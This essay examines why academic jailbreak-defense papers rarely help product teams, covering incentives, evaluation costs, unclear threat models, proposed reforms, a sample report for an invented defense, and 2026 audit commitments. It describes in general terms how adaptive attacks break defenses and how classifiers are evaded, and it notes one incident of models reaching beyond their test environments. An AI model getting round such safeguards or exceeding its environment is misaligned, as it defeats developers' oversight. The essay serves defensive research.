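Researchers who study jailbreak defenses have little reason to write papers that product teams could use, because a university researcher gets credit for a publication whether or not anyone installs the defense. Many product teams also have little reason to read these papers. Conferences, funders and companies could change these incentives, but somebody would have to pay for each change, and authors or companies could game all of them.

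### Why the papers look as they do

Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Such a rate fits easily into an abstract, and reviewers can quickly compare it with those in other papers. But it is a poor guide to quality. According to Nasr and colleagues, defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

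Better tests take far more resources. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, an attack that adds a string of gibberish to a request, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a 20-token string. That is 256,000 queries. Optimizing a separate string for each of 100 harmful requests would take 25.6 million queries, while replaying 100 stored jailbreaks takes 100. Testing with many people is also expensive.

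Nasr and colleagues blame weak testing on this cost and on the lack of good automated attacks. They didn't study how reviewers decide, so the role of publication incentives is an inference, though a plausible one, because a strong test may break the defense and leave its author without a publishable paper.

Suppose 100 teams each build a defense, and only ten of the defenses would survive an adaptive attack. Half the teams run an adaptive test. Five of those 50 teams pass and submit a paper, and the other 45 give up because their defense breaks. The remaining 50 teams run only static tests, pass them and submit. If reviewers accept everything, readers see 55 papers. Five include an adaptive test, and 45 describe a defense that would break under one. Readers would conclude that researchers rarely run adaptive tests, although half of the teams did.

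A count of published papers would therefore need careful interpretation. For image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues tracked the share of new defenses with an adaptive test. For jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues write in their survey that evaluations frequently overlook false positives and computing requirements, but they don't give a percentage. Nasr and colleagues picked their 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. A useful count would take a random sample of papers and record whether each one reports an adaptive test, the delay the defense adds, and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

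The demand for novelty also draws researchers away from work that improves products. In a competition that Davies and his team ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Much of that work is collecting better examples, adjusting thresholds and fixing reported flaws, which a researcher would struggle to present as a new idea.

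Wang, Li and Tian see a similar tendency in research on agents. They cite an earlier survey of 41 defense papers, 15 of which rely on a language model to judge the user's intent, while nine or ten rely on explicit human participation. They want the study of how people take part in security decisions to be recognized as a separate research field with its own evaluation methods. Without that recognition, a researcher who designs a better approval prompt may have trouble getting credit for it.

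University researchers also lack live traffic, production models and money for professional attackers. Rando and colleagues note that a single training run for a large model can cost millions of dollars, which rules out experiments that compare several versions trained from scratch. When they wrote in 2025, few open models worked well as agents, so researchers had few realistic systems for testing defenses against prompt injection.

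### Problems without clear limits

The subject itself is part of the difficulty. In the standard problem for image classifiers, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 and wins if the classifier mislabels the picture. The limit, the goal and the score are all clear, so researchers can compare any two defenses. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks lack this clarity in three ways.

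Jailbreaks are harder to define because the attacker may write anything. Researchers don't agree on what should count as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets a forbidden answer but learns nothing new.

Jailbreaks are also harder to defend against than attacks on image models. Ideally, a defender would train a model against the strongest possible attack. Searching for such attacks with gradients works well on images but badly on text, because text changes one token at a time. Many successful jailbreaks also depend on persuasion or long conversations, which a program can't easily optimize. Defenders therefore train on known attacks, add filters or alter the prompt at random. Rando and colleagues say that nobody can calculate how secure the resulting systems are.

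Evaluation is harder too. An attack that gets past the defense may also cause the language model that grades the answers to record a successful attack as a failure. Developers patch their products when someone reports an attack, so the next researcher can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

Because of these difficulties, authors can choose the attacks, the judge and the definition of harm, and reviewers have no standard to hold them to. Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure across the 12 defenses, so they followed each paper's own and warned readers not to compare the resulting rates.

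Rando and colleagues suggest that authors state in every paper whether they aim to protect real systems or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the paper by that aim. Work on real systems can address loosely defined harm if the danger is clear and immediate, while scientific work should address a narrower problem with exact rules. Authors could abuse this by relabeling a weak defense as science, but reviewers can prevent that by insisting on the exact rules, which would be harder for most jailbreak papers to meet than the present standard.

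### What conferences and funders could do

A conference could require a checklist with each defense paper. Authors would have to run extra tests, and volunteer reviewers would have to check the answers. The history of image classifiers suggests that authors might tick a box marked "adaptive attack" after running only a weak one. Adaptive tests became standard for image classifier defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke every defense they attacked. If the checklist named a particular attack, the result could be worse, because researchers would then build defenses to stop that attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against using automated attacks as a target.

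Checklists should work better for delay, compute use and false positives, because another group can repeat these measurements without inventing anything. Authors could still choose an easy set of harmless prompts or adjust the threshold after seeing the results, so the conference would have to set both in advance.

Nasr and colleagues also ask authors to attack their own defenses by hand and to release code with an easy way for other people to try it. Authors know their defense's weaknesses best, and an honest attempt takes only a few days. A public demonstration needs a server and someone to maintain it, and a research grant could pay for both. An author could game this by shutting the demonstration down after the conference, or by releasing one that refuses almost everything. Visitors should therefore be able to send harmless requests as well as attacks and see how many of each the defense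 blocks.

Funders could pay independent teams to replicate published defenses and try to break them. The money is most likely to come from government institutes and foundations, because a company has little reason to pay for tests of a defense it doesn't use. The work is substantial; the study by Nasr and colleagues involved 14 authors and hundreds of contestants. Teams that build their reputations by breaking defenses would also prefer fragile targets and generous attack budgets. To keep teams from choosing fragile targets, a funder can select the defenses at random, which would also provide an estimate of how often published defenses fail, a figure the field lacks. The funder can also set the attack budgets itself and publish the results for every defense tested, including those that survive.

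Competitions and bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, buy a lot of effort for the money. The prizes in Anthropic's first contest came to about $20 per hour of participants' time, or between $13 and $30 given the uncertainty about the hours. The prizes in the 2025 public demonstration came to about $15 per hour. Most participants earned nothing, so a sponsor shouldn't expect professional testers to work at these rates.

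A contest's sponsor can rig it by defining success so narrowly that hardly anyone wins, or by entering a version of its defense that blocks far too much, as Anthropic's first prototype did. Contestants can hold back a good attack until the prize rises. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell attackers which defenses are running, because a test against uninformed attackers may show only that the defense was unfamiliar.

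### What only companies can provide

A sample of real, harmless traffic would fill the largest gap in academic tests, and it would have to be large. To measure a false positive rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth in either direction, researchers need to see roughly 96 wrong blocks:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, and 96 / 0.0005 ≈ 192,000 prompts

The company would have to pay to remove personal information and to check that the prompts are harmless. It might also leave out difficult cases, such as questions from biologists, which would make every filter look better than it is. Once the sample was public, researchers could tune their filters to it. Keeping half of the sample on a server that accepts a filter and returns only its error rate would limit this tuning and reduce the privacy risk.

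Companies could also give researchers access to deployed classifiers, as some already do for the UK AI Security Institute. Davies describes work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, in which his team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. Such access also allows comparisons that outsiders can't easily make. His team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the latest models from different companies.

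The government pays for the institute's staff, and the companies contribute engineers' time. A university group would need its own funding and something to offer in return. Companies could favor friendly researchers or demand a veto over publication, so the terms of access should be public. The company would also have to keep one version of the system available, because an unannounced update could make the results impossible to repeat.

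A joint shadow deployment of an outsider's defense would come closest to answering a product team's questions, but it would take more work than any other proposal. Engineers would have to connect research code to a production system, protect users' data and review the flags. Developers could do this for only a few defenses a year, so they would need simpler tests to choose the candidates. A developer might also publish the results only when its own system performs better. Before the test, both sides should agree to release the flag rate, the added delay and the number of attacks that only the new defense caught.

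### A one-page report

Even without a company's help, authors could give product teams much more information than an abstract contains. Here is an example report for an invented defense, PauseCheck. PauseCheck reads the model's internal states as the model writes. If an answer looks suspicious, it pauses the text while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier checks the exchange.

| Item | Result |
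|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer wants help making a chemical weapon, knows how PauseCheck works and sees only the product's replies |
| Static attacks | 4% of 200 harmful requests succeed, with one stored jailbreak each |
| Adaptive attacks | 31% of the same requests succeed within 100 attempts each, compared with 90% without PauseCheck; eight paid attackers worked 400 hours |
| False positives at a threshold fixed in advance | 20 of 100,000 ordinary requests (0.02%) and 120 of 2,000 harmless chemistry questions (6%) |
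| Added delay | 2 ms for 97% of requests and 250 ms for the other 3% |
| Compute overhead | About 0.5% on a model with 27 billion weights |
| Access needed | The model's internal states |
| Work for each new model | 20 hours on one graphics processor, three days of an engineer's time, and a repeat of all the tests |

An ordinary abstract might mention only the 4%. The rest of the table lets three different companies reach a decision in a few minutes.

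| Product | Traffic per day | Wrong blocks per day | Could it use PauseCheck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant built on a closed model | 10 million requests | Irrelevant | No, because the shop can't read the internal states |
| Chemistry tutor that a university runs on an open model | 20,000 questions, nearly all about chemistry | About 1,200 | No, unless a higher threshold works |
| General chatbot from a model developer | 10 million requests | About 2,000 | Yes |

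The shop needs only the line about access. The university can install PauseCheck, and it would expect four wrong blocks a day based on the headline false positive rate. The separate figure for chemistry questions shows that it should expect 1,200.

Suppose again that a wrong block costs the developer $1 and the average missed attack costs $1 million. The wrong blocks cost $2,000 a day, so PauseCheck breaks even if it stops one additional attack every 500 days. The developer should also check the delay, because one answer in 33 pauses for a quarter of a second even though the 95th percentile is only 2 ms. That pause is harmless in a text chat but might be noticeable in a voice product.

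At $20 an hour, the 400 hours of attacks would cost $8,000, which many research grants could cover. Professional attackers would cost several times as much. The 31% also depends on who the attackers were, and an author could hire weak ones. The report should therefore include how the author chose them, and a later team should be able to add a line with its own result.

### Auditors and minimum controls

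Governments and auditors could give developers a reason to ask for such figures. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
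- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Mascellino's account of the accord doesn't mention jailbreaks. A classifier that stops customers from getting help with a chemical weapon would plausibly count as a control on chemical risk, but a filter against harassment or fraud probably would not. The accord also says that models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. That wording followed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, which is a different problem from jailbreaking.

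Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to each hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, one company's could be much weaker than another's.

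Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. A firm could assess controls it helped design. It could also agree to examine very little, and customers might take its favorable report as approval of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them with careless work. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict qualifications. Her argument still holds, because a developer could meet the commitment with either a thorough or a superficial audit.

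An audit of jailbreak safeguards would be more informative if the auditor asked for the figures in the PauseCheck report, especially the attack success rate at a stated budget. Developers would then have a reason to pay for adaptive tests and publish comparable results. This might not help outside researchers, because an auditor checking whether a company's controls work doesn't need to ask whether a published paper offers a better defense.

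The accord also binds only six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It does not cover Microsoft, which supplies filters to Azure OpenAI customers, or the banks and shops that build on other firms' models. Commercial certification may reach some of the companies it leaves out. Desai describes a new offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification provider AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. She warns that audits could become too expensive for small firms.

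State law is another source of pressure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California is implementing its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after it passed, and argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. If such laws came to require disclosure of a model's safeguards, researchers could at least see which defenses companies use and what they still lack.

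### The case for research without an immediate use

None of these proposals suits every paper. Rewarding only deployable defenses would discourage work on simplified problems, from which scientists often learn more than from realistic ones. Rando and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks in which the attacker may only add a prefix of fixed length. Real attackers wouldn't follow this rule, but researchers could use it to measure whether one defense beats another.

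The general forms of erase-and-check are too slow for a product, but its guarantee is exact, so a later method can improve on it by a known amount. That isn't possible with a filter that scored 98% on last year's jailbreaks.

Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that researchers left such toy problems behind because they wanted to protect real systems. They answer that if the field can't make progress on carefully limited problems, it has little hope of making progress on open-ended ones. However, working on limited problems doesn't guarantee success. After a decade of work, classifiers still mislabel images whose pixels have been changed slightly.

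It can also be hard to foresee which research will be useful. Researchers used probes for years to study what neural networks represent before developers used them to guard products. Some of that delay may have been avoidable, because a university group with a shared sample of real traffic might have discovered earlier that ordinary probes fail on very long prompts.

Even a good comparison can mislead reviewers about which defense will be adopted. In Zou and colleagues' 2024 tests, circuit breakers stopped more attacks than a linear probe did, even though none of the attacks were designed to evade the probe. A reviewer predicting which of the two would end up in a product would have had good reason to choose circuit breakers, but Google and OpenAI have since deployed probes.
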